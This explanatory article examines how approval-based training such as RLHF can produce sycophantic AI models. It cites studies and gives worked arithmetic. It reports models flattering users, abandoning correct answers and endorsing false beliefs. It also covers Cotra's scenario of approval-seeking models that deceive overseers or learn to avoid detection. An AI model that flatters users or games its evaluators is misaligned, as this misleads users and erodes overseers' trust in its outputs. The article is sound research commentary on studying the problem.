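# Judging AI Outputs by Approval: Sycophancy, Conformism and the Alternatives

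## How approval becomes a score and a training signal

Developers of language models can score a program with a unit test and a proof with a proof checker, but most chatbot answers can't be checked this way. So developers ask a person or another model which of several answers is best. Approval-based evaluation scores an output by whether an evaluator likes, prefers or endorses it. The evaluator may be a paid rater, a user, an expert or another model, and the score may be used to train a model or to rank it against other models. Critics suspect that this criterion is inherently biased towards answers that flatter the person addressed or repeat what people already accept. Defenders hold that approval from an evaluator who is well placed to judge is good evidence of quality, and often the only evidence available.

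Suppose a user with a cold writes that antibiotics will clear it up and asks how soon to expect an improvement. One reply explains that viruses cause colds and antibiotics act on bacteria, so the course would bring side effects and no benefit. Another congratulates the user on acting early and promises an improvement within a few days. An evaluator reads both and picks one. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) built similar comparisons from a list of misconceptions. Their evaluators, crowd-workers who had no part in the exchange, sometimes picked the agreeable reply. When a user presses a thumbs-up button, the evaluator is the person who holds the belief.

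### From one choice to a trained model

Developers usually train a model on such choices through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides the process into four steps: people rank outputs, the developer combines the rankings where several people judged the same output, the developer uses the rankings to train a reward model that can score any output, and the developer fine-tunes the language model to produce outputs that score higher.

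Suppose 100 people see the antibiotics pair and 60 choose the agreeing reply. If the developer records only the majority choice, the agreeing reply counts as a clear win and the 40 dissenting votes are discarded. Recording the proportion would show that the vote was fairly close.

To turn choices into numbers, developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each reply a reward $r$ and sets the probability that an evaluator prefers A to B at

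$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of one half. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding ten points to both doesn't change it. The 60–40 split corresponds to a reward difference of $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41, in favour of the agreeing reply.

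The reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a reply and returns such a number. Developers adjust it until the probabilities it implies fit the recorded choices as well as possible, then apply it to prompts no evaluator saw. The comparison data include each choice but not the reason for it. An evaluator may have picked the agreeing reply because it was warmer or shorter, or because the evaluator also believes in antibiotics for colds, and all of these reasons enter the reward in the same way. The agreement gap is the average reward for endorsing a user's false belief minus the average reward for correcting it. In this one invented pair, it is 0.41.

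Training then pushes the language model towards high rewards while holding it near its starting point. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the objective for a prompt $x$ as

$$\max_{\pi(\cdot\mid x)} \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta^{-1}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, meaning the probabilities with which the model gives each possible reply $y$, and $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the policy before this stage of training. The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they differ more. Without the penalty, the best policy would always give the single highest-scoring reply, even if the reward model had overrated it. The number $\beta$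 sets the optimisation pressure. A larger $\beta$ gives the penalty less weight, so training moves the model further from $\pi_{\text{base}}$ to increase reward.

The objective has an exact solution,

$$\pi^{\star}_{\beta}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)},$$

which practical training algorithms only approximate. Each reply keeps its original probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Suppose the starting model could give only the two replies about antibiotics and agreed 20% of the time. With a reward difference of 0.41, each unit of $\beta$ multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5. At $\beta = 1$ the trained model agrees 27% of the time, and at $\beta = 5$ it agrees 65% of the time. Had 60 of the 100 evaluators picked the correction instead, the same arithmetic would have cut agreement to 14% and then to 3%. Everything turns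 on the sign of the gap, and Shapira and colleagues prove general conditions under which agreement with false beliefs rises or falls.

The meaning of $\beta$ varies between papers. Many multiply the penalty by $\beta$, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) does, so the solution contains $e^{r/\beta}$ instead of $e^{\beta r}$. With that notation, a large $\beta$ means that training changes the model less, and a value of 5 is equivalent to 0.2 in the other notation.

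Best-of-N selection uses the same reward model without further training. The system draws N replies from the starting model, scores them all and returns the highest-scoring one. A larger N means more optimisation pressure, because the top reply in a larger sample tends to score higher.

Some methods skip the reward model but still train on someone's choices between two replies. The best known, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), takes the exact solution above and solves it for the reward. The result is a function of the ratio between the probabilities that the trained and starting models give a reply, plus a term that is the same for every reply to a given prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so the shared term cancels and developers can fit the language model directly to the comparisons.

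### Other places where approval is the score

Users rate a reply by pressing thumbs up or thumbs down, and developers can use these ratings to train a model. OpenAI added a reward based on them when it trained an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users.

Public preference leaderboards collect approval from volunteers. On LMArena, which began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better reply, and the site computes ratings from the votes. A developer who tries several versions of a model there and releases the one voters liked best is doing something close to best-of-N, even though the leaderboard itself doesn't train the model.

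Developers also use language models to grade or compare outputs in place of people, at a fraction of the cost. Sharma and colleagues report that Anthropic trained the reward model for Claude 2 on human judgements of helpfulness and AI judgements of harmlessness. In their own study, they used GPT-4 to judge whether one piece of feedback was more positive than another. Human approval has usually shaped the model judge's own training, so the judge can pass on any biases in that approval.

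All of these are in use in 2026. Coyne calls RLHF the dominant way of training on human preferences and notes the growing popularity of DPO. It is much harder to find out how much weight each source of approval carries in a given commercial model. Coyne observes that technical reports often explain the choice of raters and instructions only partly or not at all. Developers also train on verifiable rewards, which are scores from automatic checks such as unit tests and don't require anyone's approval.

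### Sycophancy

Sycophancy means fitting an answer to the views or self-image of the person addressed in a way that compromises accuracy or sound judgement. The everyday meaning is narrower. The dictionary entries collected in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) mostly describe insincere praise of powerful people by someone who wants something from them. Experimenters can seldom observe intent, as Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues point out in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (2026), so research on language models has largely dropped motive from the definition and looks for a pattern in the outputs instead.

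Shapira and colleagues count a reply as sycophantic when the user's message conveys a false stance and the reply endorses it. The stance can be implied, as when someone asks why the so-called experts lie about climate change. Under this definition, a wrong answer to a neutral question is a mistake rather than sycophancy.

Sharma and colleagues measured four forms of sycophancy in five AI assistants from 2023, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Newer models have since replaced all five, but researchers still use the four categories.

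- **Biased feedback.** The experimenters asked for comments on maths solutions, arguments and poems, then asked again with a sentence added to the effect that the user liked, disliked or had written the text. The assistants were warmer about the same text when the user claimed to like it or to have written it, and colder when the user disliked it.
- **Giving way to "are you sure?"** After an answer, the experimenters replied that they did not think it was right. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. Some deference is reasonable, since a challenge is weak evidence of an error, but the assistants also abandoned correct answers about which they had stated high confidence.
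- **Tailoring answers to a hinted view.** A user who suggested a wrong answer, while adding "I'm really not sure", lowered accuracy by up to 27%, with Llama 2 the worst affected and GPT-4 the least.
- **Repeating a user's mistakes.** The experimenters took 15 famous poems that each assistant could attribute correctly and asked for an analysis under the wrong poet's name. Given John Donne's "Song" as the work of Sylvia Plath, an assistant would often discuss it as Plath's. It had the right answer available and did not give it.

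Each of these tests needs a correct answer, or at least a text whose quality stays fixed while the user's attitude changes. Much of what people ask has neither. If someone describes a quarrel with a sister and asks whether it was fair to walk out, there is no factual claim for a grader to mark. Social sycophancy is the unwarranted affirmation of a person's actions, perspective or self-image in cases like this. Cheng (2025) warns that it can leave people feeling vindicated whether or not they acted well. According to Ye and colleagues, the ELEPHANT benchmark checks models' replies for emotional validation, indirectness, acceptance of the user's framing and moral endorsement, and compares them with replies from ordinary people. Using the human replies as the standard is open to dispute.

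For recent models, Ye and colleagues cite an April 2026 study by Anthropic of about 38,000 conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations, 25% of those about relationships, and 18% of those in which the user pushed back. Anthropic was measuring its own product, but the conversations came from real use rather than from prompts written to provoke sycophancy.

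### Conformism

Conformism is favoring what a group already accepts, regardless of its merits. In the early 1980s, most doctors believed that stress and excess acid caused stomach ulcers. Suppose a student with no opinion on the matter had asked what causes ulcers, and a panel of physicians had compared a textbook answer with one that blamed a bacterium. Most of them would probably have preferred the textbook answer. The bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*, later proved to cause most ulcers. A system trained on the panel's choices would have given the same wrong answer to everyone who asked, even though nobody had flattered the student.

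In the antibiotics case, a model that tells the believer that antibiotics cure colds and tells a sceptic that they do not is sycophantic, because its answer depends on who is asking. A conformist model would give both users the same answer and change it only if the group's opinion changed. If a user brought up a fringe theory, a sycophantic model would endorse it, while a conformist one would dismiss it. Agreeing with a consensus is not a fault in itself. The consensus on colds and antibiotics is right, so a conformist model would have served the user well.

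Experiments do not always separate sycophancy from conformism. *TRUTH DECAY* (2025), a study of sycophancy in multi-turn conversations, includes challenges in which the user cites the "general consensus" or says that everyone they know believes the wrong answer. A model that gives way might be following the user or the crowd the user invokes, and the test counts both as sycophancy.

### Disagreement over what counts

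Researchers define sycophancy differently. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) covers only agreement with false claims and exaggerated praise of the user, and treats these as separate behaviours. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) defines sycophancy as active affirmation of a user's views and reasoning. That would include affirming a sound view, which the definition of Shapira and colleagues would exclude.

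Ye and colleagues reviewed 70 papers and sorted the sycophantic behaviours by whether the model responds to the user's position or to the user as a person, and by whether it does so openly or through tone, framing and omission. Forty-four of the papers dealt with open agreement with a checkable error, and only one dealt with quiet deference to a user's supposed abilities.

They then asked 106 experts, 47 of whom had written papers in the review, to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). While 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, they disagreed widely about which behaviours qualify. The reliability of a single expert's ratings was 0.184, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. The reliability of the whole panel's average was 0.960, but this isn't evidence of consensus, because averaging 106 raters who agree this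 weakly is enough to produce that figure. Some of the spread may come from experts using the scale differently rather than having different ideas of what sycophancy is.

Experts rated accommodation to a user's position as sycophantic whether it was open (1.13 on average) or implicit (1.20). They also rated open behaviour towards the user as a person, such as unwarranted praise, as sycophantic (1.15), but rated implicit forms close to neutral (0.14). One researcher may therefore consider a model sycophantic for leaving out criticism to spare someone's feelings, while another considers it tactful.

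Of the panel, 88.7% also agreed that RLHF or preference learning is the primary cause of sycophancy, and 74.5% agreed that users prefer sycophantic replies. These are informed opinions from a sample that was 84% academic, not direct measurements of what causes sycophancy or what users prefer.

How a benchmark defines sycophancy can reverse its ranking of models. SycEval, which tests whether models yield to factual rebuttals, ranked Gemini the most sycophantic of the models it covered, while ELEPHANT ranked it the least. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported changes designed to reduce sycophancy, but ELEPHANT still found the model substantially sycophantic when people asked it for personal advice.

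## The view that approval rewards pleasing over truth

Some critics argue that approval is a flawed criterion even when evaluators are careful. They reason that a conscientious evaluator still approves of whatever seems good, so training for approval will favour answers that seem good over answers that are right wherever the two differ. On this view, giving evaluators clearer instructions and more time would not fully solve the problem.

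### A cook and a doctor before a jury of children

The argument dates back at least to Plato's *Gorgias* (1925 translation), a dialogue from the fourth century BC in which Socrates classes rhetoric as a branch of flattery and compares it to cookery. He says medicine aims at health, while cooks aim at pleasure but claim to know which foods are good for the body. If a cook and a doctor had to compete before children, or before men as foolish as children, over which of them understood wholesome food, he argues, the doctor would starve.

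Near the end of the dialogue, the cook prosecutes the doctor before the same kind of jury. He tells the children that the doctor cuts and burns them and makes them fast and swallow bitter drinks, while he gave them plenty of nice things. Plato's Socrates predicts that if the doctor truthfully replied that he did it all for their health, he would only provoke an outcry. Socrates expects to fare no better in an Athenian court, because his speeches aim at what is best and not at what is most pleasant. An Athenian jury condemned the historical Socrates to death in 399 BC.

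The children in the story could listen to every word and still vote for the cook, because they can't learn from listening what food does to the body. The comparison shows that sincere, attentive voters can choose the wrong candidate every time, and that an honest defence can fail because the jury finds it unwelcome.

It also assumes that the jurors are children who know no medicine, judge a treatment by how it feels, and vote before its effects show, and that no second doctor testifies. Jenks (2007), in *The Sound of Silence*, describes Socrates' worry about rhetoric as one of the ignorant persuading the ignorant. Socrates allows that a doctor or an athletic trainer can recognise a body that only looks healthy. Irani, in *The Purpose of Rhetorical Form in Plato*, finds in the dialogue a distinction between merely convincing people and teaching them. If the doctor had time to teach the jurors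 some medicine, they would soon be better able to judge the treatment.

Knowledge might not be enough, though. According to *Pleasure, Persuasion and the Good in Plato's "Gorgias"* (2004), a Princeton dissertation, rhetoric persuades because it gratifies people's desire to have their values and ways of life confirmed, a desire that Socrates' questioning frustrates. Experts can have that desire too.

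### From the jury to machine training

Ajeya Cotra, in *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (2021), also imagines a child as the judge. An eight-year-old inherits a company worth $1 trillion and must hire an adult to run it, without seeing CVs or references. The child can ask candidates to explain their strategies, but a terrible strategy may sound good to an eight-year-old. Hiring the adult whose decisions best match the child's own would also fail, because an eight-year-old's decisions would ruin the company. A trial period would only show which candidate makes the child happiest or seems to be making the most money.

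The child stands for the people training a powerful model, and hiring stands for training. One kind of candidate is what Cotra calls a sycophant, a model that single-mindedly pursues human approval. Her term is broader than the sycophancy researchers measure in chatbots, because a model can seek approval without agreeing with anyone's opinion. Her example is a financial adviser model that earns approval by making its customers money. It might invest their money in Ponzi schemes, whose returns look excellent until the schemes collapse.

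*Accidentally teaching AI models to deceive us*, an interview with Cotra, describes sycophants as wanting praise even for actions they know people would reject. The worry that approval rewards pleasing over truth also applies to models without such wants or knowledge. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) raises it about any system rewarded for people's reactions to its texts, such as ratings by crowd-workers, clicks, sales or donations. If false headlines attract more clicks, the system will learn to write them, even if its owner never intended this and the system barely represents the difference between true and false. An owner who notices may have little incentive to fix a system that is performing well.

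### The argument in four premises

Put together, the case runs as follows.

1. Evaluators respond to how an answer appears to them, and have no direct access to whether it is right.
2. On some questions, a wrong answer appears better than a correct one.
3. Optimisation makes high-scoring answers more likely, whatever earned them the score, so it will favour those wrong answers.
4. Pleasing an evaluator is often cheaper than being right, so many of the wrong answers that training favours will be pleasing ones.

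It follows that training on approval will, on some questions, reward pleasing answers over true ones, and that more optimisation pressure will make this worse. The point about cost explains why the error favours pleasing answers. Without it, evaluators might just as easily overrate answers that are gloomy or full of jargon.

Training on approval favours flattery over correctness only if evaluators systematically lean towards flattery. The argument doesn't rely on carelessness, which wouldn't be enough on its own. Suppose 80% of attentive evaluators would pick a correct reply over a flattering one, but half of all evaluators click at random. The correct reply still gets 65% of the votes. Its lead in reward shrinks from 1.39 to 0.62, but training continues to favour it.

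### What evaluators can see

Evaluators judge by appearances, almost by definition. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025), a preprint, gives the example of a model that answers 50 questions with 70% confidence and gets 35 right. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but if it states every answer flatly, a reader can't tell the 35 correct answers from the 15 wrong ones.

Evaluators also can't solve this simply by rewarding modest language. In *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?*, Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2024) point out that a model may write "I'm not sure" because those words are likely in the context, however reliable it is on the question. They also argue that the reward model puts a further step between people and facts. Developers use one partly to reduce the human input they need, which leaves people fewer chances to notice factual errors.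 A journal published the paper in 2025 as *Helpful, harmless, honest?*.

But how an answer appears depends on how the evaluator has checked it. Someone who looks up a citation and finds no such article is still judging by appearances, and has caught the error. In this broad sense, the premise applies to every finite check, including a unit test, which covers only the cases its author thought of. So the premise can't by itself show that approval is a worse criterion than the alternatives. Whether evaluators have enough evidence to rule out wrong answers is an empirical question, and the answer will vary by subject.

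### Where appearance and truth come apart

The claim that a wrong answer sometimes looks better than a right one is also empirical, but one example is enough to establish it, and the experiments on misled raters provide more than one. How often this happens and how much better the wrong answer looks matter much more.

Evans and colleagues give two reasons to expect approval to reward pleasing over truth. People can quickly judge whether a statement is witty or appealing, but checking whether it is true can be slow and difficult. There are also some statements they can't evaluate at all, just as a hunter-gatherer couldn't evaluate "birds evolved from dinosaurs". Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues add that paid raters have an incentive to submit the ratings they expect their mostly Western employers to want. A rater may therefore mark down an answer they recognise as better.

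DeVilling goes further and argues that truth earns no reward at all. The argument draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between lying and bullshit. A liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it, whereas a bullshitter is indifferent to it and cares only about the impression made. DeVilling holds that RLHF builds this indifference into models because it rewards fluency, helpfulness and tone, "none of which encode truth". The result is a "polite liar" that will tell a customer a parcel should arrive in three to five business days without access to shipping records.

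This overstates the case. If evaluators catch some errors and mark them down, correct answers will score higher on average, so training will indirectly reward truth. DeVilling describes the paper as conceptual and presents no new data. The paper cites a 2023 study in which evaluators preferred a chatbot's replies to physicians' for quality and empathy, but that study didn't independently check accuracy. Its result is therefore as compatible with the chatbot having been right as with indifference to truth.

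Confident falsehoods also have other causes. Evans and colleagues report that when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, GPT-3 answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. They attribute such answers to its training to imitate human text, which contains plenty of superstition. A false answer is evidence against training on approval only if that training made the answer more likely.

### What optimisation finds

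Given a fixed reward, the claim about optimisation is mostly mathematics. Suppose a starting model answers a question correctly 999 times in 1,000 and otherwise gives a polished wrong answer. Suppose also that evaluators who see both prefer the wrong one 88% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 2. Under the exact solution to the RLHF objective, the odds of the wrong answer are multiplied by $e^{2\beta}$:

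| Optimisation pressure | Share of wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1% |
| $\beta = 1$ | 0.7% |
| $\beta = 3$ | 29% |
| $\beta = 5$ | 96% |

A developer who read a few dozen of the starting model's answers would probably have found nothing wrong. In this sense, optimisation searches for answers where approval and truth differ. But real training can't reinforce such a rare answer if it never samples it, so how closely practice follows the formula is an empirical question.

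Developers can penalize an answer once its flaw comes to light, as the flaw in a Ponzi scheme eventually would. Cotra thinks it very unclear whether such corrections would make a model honest or just better at avoiding detection. Requiring sincerity may not help either. Evans and colleagues warn that if a falsehood earns reward, a system required to say only what it believes has an incentive to believe the falsehood.

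### Whether pleasing is cheaper

In Plato's version of this premise, Socrates says that medicine is based on an investigation of the patient's nature and the reasons for its treatments, while cookery aims at pleasure without any investigation of even what pleasure is. In a similar example from DeVilling, a user asked a coding assistant for a function using a "hypothetical" Python library called FastJSON, and the assistant supplied tidy code and assured the user that the library was faster than the standard one. Familiar syntax is enough to make such code look right, but it won't run unless the library exists.

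On other questions, a true answer is the easier way to win approval. A model that has learned the capital of France gains no approval by naming another city, since most evaluators would notice the error. To convince a well-informed evaluator, a false answer has to fit everything that person can check, and producing one may be harder than answering correctly. This premise depends more than the other three on the subject and on who is judging.

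Cotra reports that optimists and pessimists disagree about which behaviours are easiest for a model to learn. Optimists expect that rewarding honest answers where people can check them will tend to produce a model that is also honest where they can't, because always answering honestly is the simplest pattern to learn. Pessimists expect other patterns to be easier. Cotra compares this to training a network on red objects of a single shape. Researchers have found that such networks usually learn the colour, although people expect them to learn the shape. Both rules fit the training examples perfectly, so nobody can tell from a high score which one the network has learned.

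The argument doesn't need the premise that finding the truth takes effort when a model already knows the answer. In Sharma and colleagues' test with misattributed poems, the assistants could already identify the real author. Like the doctor on trial, they knew the right answer but might be judged by people who didn't want to hear it. If evaluators dislike being corrected, training can favour flattery even in these cases.

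### A strong claim and a weak claim

The strong claim is that any approval criterion rewards pleasing over truth, whoever the evaluator is. The weak claim is that this happens when evaluators are hurried or uninformed, or when the answer flatters them.

Most of these authors support only the weak claim. Plato stipulates that his jury is ignorant. Evans and colleagues argue that if people don't reliably penalise falsehoods, the system will probably produce some, but that feedback which does reliably penalise them may produce a truthful system. DeVilling calls the problem structural, yet proposes training raters to penalise unjustified assertions and reward admissions of ignorance. That remedy still relies on approval, so it could work only if the strong claim were false. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues do call value alignment impossible from a purely technical point of view, but mainly because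 people's values differ and change. Disagreement about values doesn't show that evaluators must misjudge facts.

A test of the weak claim would need questions with independently known answers and evaluators randomly assigned to different conditions. Some would have a few seconds to judge each reply, and others an hour with reference works. Some would judge replies that praised their own opinions, and others would judge the same replies as bystanders. If the claim is right, evaluators who are rushed or flattered will choose pleasing errors more often, not just make more random errors.

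No experiment on hurried crowd-workers could establish the strong claim. Researchers would have to keep improving the evaluators' knowledge, time and tools, train hard against their verdicts at each stage, and find that pleasing errors won every time. Even then, they would need a further argument to extend the result to "any evaluator". A single clear exception would refute the claim, and a short proof that a mathematician checks line by line before endorsing it seems to be one. If endorsing a properly checked answer counts as verification rather than approval, the strong claim becomes true by definition, and developers can no longer learn anything from it about expert raters. The claim remains a serious possibility for questions that no available evaluator can check, and Evans and colleagues expect more of these as systems come to express ideas that people could not have produced themselves.

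## The view that approval is good evidence when the evaluator is well placed

A defender of approval can accept Plato's point that a jury of children would side with a cook against a doctor. Doctors with the patient's notes and time to read them would make a better jury, and if they prefer one treatment to another, their preference is good evidence that it is better. On this view, the cook wins because the wrong people are judging, so developers should choose better evaluators. They can't do without human evaluators altogether, since people also have to decide which unit tests to write and which textbooks to trust.

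What makes an evaluator well placed depends on the evaluator's job. Coyne distinguishes three jobs that developers give raters, often without making clear which they mean. Raters may apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for, give evidence about some fact, or exercise authority over the system on behalf of a population. Coyne leaves open whether this distinction helps to explain sycophancy, but it does affect how to interpret "the rater preferred it", which amounts to admitting an error in one job and settles the matter in another.

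### Extending the designers' judgement

In the extension role, raters try to answer as the designers would, and the designers may overrule any answer they disagree with. Coyne's main example is InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI described in 2022. Its developers wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences. They answered raters' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room, and they chose raters using a soft cut-off of 75% agreement with their own judgements.

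Suppose the designers want the person who asks about antibiotics to get a kind but clear correction, but a rater picks the reply that promises an improvement within days because it is friendlier. The rater's preference doesn't justify that choice, just as an interpreter's preference wouldn't justify improving on the speaker's words. The verdict is sycophantic because it puts the rater's or the user's pleasure in place of the designers' standard. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues worry that raters guess what their employers want, but a rater in the extension role is supposed to do that.

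If the designers themselves like being agreed with, though, accurate raters will pass that taste on to the model, and a high rate of agreement between raters and designers won't reveal it. Coyne does see an advantage in the arrangement, because it keeps responsibility with the developers. If the model flatters people, the developers can't say they were deferring to independent judges.

### Approval after reflection

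A system could extend judgements other than the designers' first reaction. In 2014 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed approval-directed agents, which do whatever their overseer, after careful thought, would approve of. In Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano states the rule as choosing the action $a$ with the highest $V(a)$, where $V(a)$ is how good the human operator would consider the action on reflection.

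A thumbs-up records what a user felt in the few seconds after reading a reply, often with nothing else to go on. $V(a)$ represents the verdict the operator would reach with enough time and with AI assistants to explain what the agent knows, though the operator may never give that verdict. The user with a cold might press thumbs-up for the reply that agrees with them, then prefer the correction after half an hour with a pharmacist. An approval-directed agent would go by the later preference.

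Christiano argues that this reflection needn't be endless. Judging whether a whole future is good might require a person to become far wiser than anyone is now, but judging a single action only requires the overseer to know what the agent knows. Suppose an agent must choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. The overseer only has to work out which box is more likely to contain it given the agent's evidence, after thinking about the question at least as much as the agent can. If overseers could always do this, an agent could no longer win approval for an answer it had good grounds to think wrong, though it could still be honestly mistaken.

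*MONA* (2025) describes a similar training method. The agent receives the immediate reward for an action plus an overseer's estimate of how much the action improved its future prospects. It gets no credit for what happens later, so it has no incentive to learn a long plan that the overseer can't follow. An overseer who is easily flattered would still overrate flattering steps.

Considered approval can be manipulated. Christiano concedes that if an agent chooses actions for the approval they will get, just looking at those actions may distort a person's judgement. He adds that the incentive to manipulate applies only to actions the agent shows someone, not to those it carries out. Still, he reports that some safety researchers consider the problem a deal-breaker.

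More time to reflect doesn't clearly help, because people who spend longer with persuasive assistants are also exposed to more persuasion, and assistants trained on approval may have the same habits as the agent. Christiano expects that in practice, reflection would have to be fairly short, perhaps a week of interaction between people and existing AI systems. He calls it a big open question whether that would leave people well enough informed. Debate between models, delayed ratings and raters other than the user are all attempts to get closer to considered approval, but each still ends with a real person giving a verdict at a particular time.

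### Giving evidence about a fact

When approval serves as evidence, designers have reason to change their minds if raters disagree with them, because the raters may know something they don't. In Coyne's example, a pharmacist judges whether a model has stated the correct dosage of a medicine, which the designers usually have no special knowledge of. The pharmacist's preference for one reply counts only so far as it depends on whether the dosage is correct. If the pharmacist picks a reply because it compliments the question, or because it recommends the dose the pharmacist has always given, the verdict is sycophantic and the designers should discard it. Coyne suggests asking raters questions that call on their knowledge, such as whether, given what they know, the output is true.

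Sometimes the fact in question is what a community believes or values. Coyne's example is whether it is offensive to reproduce offensive words from popular songs. Here a rater's own reaction is evidence, because the raters work like a sample in an opinion poll, and "I didn't mind it" is a good answer. A rater who did mind is sycophantic if they hide it to please the developer. For a question about a dosage, the majority's answer may be enough, but when the question is about a community's views, Coyne also recommends recording the proportion of raters on each side, because a split of 60 to 40 is what the developer wants to know.

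### What a crowd adds

Trusting a majority on factual questions has a mathematical basis. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published a theorem about juries that choose between a right and a wrong answer. Suppose 101 judges compare a true reply with a false one, and each independently picks the true one with probability $p$. The majority is right if at least 51 of them are, which has probability

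$$P(\text{majority right}) = \sum_{k=51}^{101} \binom{101}{k}\, p^{k} (1-p)^{101-k}.$$

Each term is the probability that exactly $k$ judges are right. At $p = 0.6$, about 61 judges are right on average, with a standard deviation of about 5, so the majority is wrong only if the number falls roughly two or more standard deviations below that average. The sum is about 98%. At $p = 0.45$, the average is about 45, and the majority is right only about 16% of the time.

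So pooling evaluators' judgments amplifies whatever lean they have. Random clicking can't bring their accuracy below 50%, but a flattering reply could. On questions where evaluators lean even slightly towards flattery, hiring more of them makes the verdict worse.

The theorem also requires the judges' votes to be independent, which is a stronger condition than the judges not influencing one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that the votes of judges who never meet and vote in secret can still be correlated because they share causes. The judges may have seen the same misleading evidence or learned the same concepts from the same teachers. If one of them is wrong, that raises the chance that something misled them all.

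A small change to the example shows how much this matters. Suppose each judge is right 70% of the time on three-quarters of the questions, but only 30% of the time on the remaining quarter, where a popular misconception makes the false reply attractive. Each judge is still right 60% of the time overall.

| Judges | Independent, each right 60% | Independent, each right 45% | Right 60% on average, with a shared misconception |
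|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 45% | 60% |
| 3 | 65% | 43% | 64% |
| 11 | 75% | 37% | 71% |
| 101 | 98% | 16% | 75% |
| 1,001 | over 99.9% | 0.1% | 75% |

When the judges share a misconception, the crowd is more accurate than a single judge, but adding more judges cannot raise its accuracy above 75%. It gets almost every ordinary question right and almost every question affected by the misconception wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is the general pattern once one allows for common causes. A very large group's accuracy depends on whether the circumstances favour the truth or mislead, so the group can at best be "as good as the facts".

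Statisticians summarise the loss as an effective number of independent judges,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho},$$

where $k$ is now the number of judges and $\rho$ is the average correlation between their errors. In the example, $\rho$ is 0.125, so the 101 judges are worth about 7.5 independent ones. With more judges, the figure approaches $1/\rho$, or 8. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives a ceiling of this kind for model judges whose errors stay positively correlated.

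In practice the correlation can be much higher. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine language models from seven model families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, while independent judges with the same individual error patterns would be expected to get about 94% right. The best single model scored 71.8%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

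Kohli estimates that panels of people are about twice as independent as panels of model judges, which would support a defender who trusts human evaluators more than models. But the comparison is slightly unfair to the models, because the "correct" answer to each item was the majority view of 100 people, and Kohli drew the simulated human panels from those same people's answers. If most of the 100 shared a mistake, it would count as the correct answer.

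A well-placed group must therefore have members who are each more often right than wrong on the kind of question at hand, and who would make mistakes for different reasons. Developers can arrange some of that variety. Coyne argues that for judgements of harm, it matters more that raters come from a wide range of backgrounds than that they mirror the population, because people in different situations notice different harms.

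### Exercising authority

When raters exercise authority, their verdicts count because of who the raters are. Coyne compares such a group to a small legislature whose decisions give developers a reason to act even when the developers think those decisions are mistaken. Similarly, Caputo (2026) points out in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* that precedent sometimes obliges judges to follow decisions they disagree with.

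Coyne's example is whether a chatbot should take a stance on who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to answer. There is a fact about who won, but Coyne thinks the public should have a binding say in whether a system that millions of people use should speak on the subject. If a representative group prefers that the chatbot answer, that preference is the decision. It isn't accurate or inaccurate, just as a town council's vote on library opening hours isn't true or false.

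Sycophancy is still possible, but here it means that a member of the group fails to represent anyone. He might vote to please the company that pays for the exercise, or choose the reply that praises people like himself, even though the group was asked how the system should treat everybody.

Authority is also hard to acquire. Coyne holds that the group must be a random or representative selection of the population and that the designers must consent, at least implicitly, to being bound by it. A lone rater lacks this authority, and so does someone who presses thumbs-up in a private chat, at least over what the system tells other people. Votes on a public leaderboard come from whoever chose to visit, so a developer can't claim a public mandate from them either. A properly chosen group can decide how cautious a chatbot should be about discussing medicines, but even its vote has no effect on which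 dose is safe.

Coyne considers it incoherent to mix authority and extension. A developer that keeps only the raters who agree with it has removed the independence that would have given their verdicts authority. If it later defends a flattering model by saying that people preferred it, the developer is blaming the public for a choice that the developer controlled.

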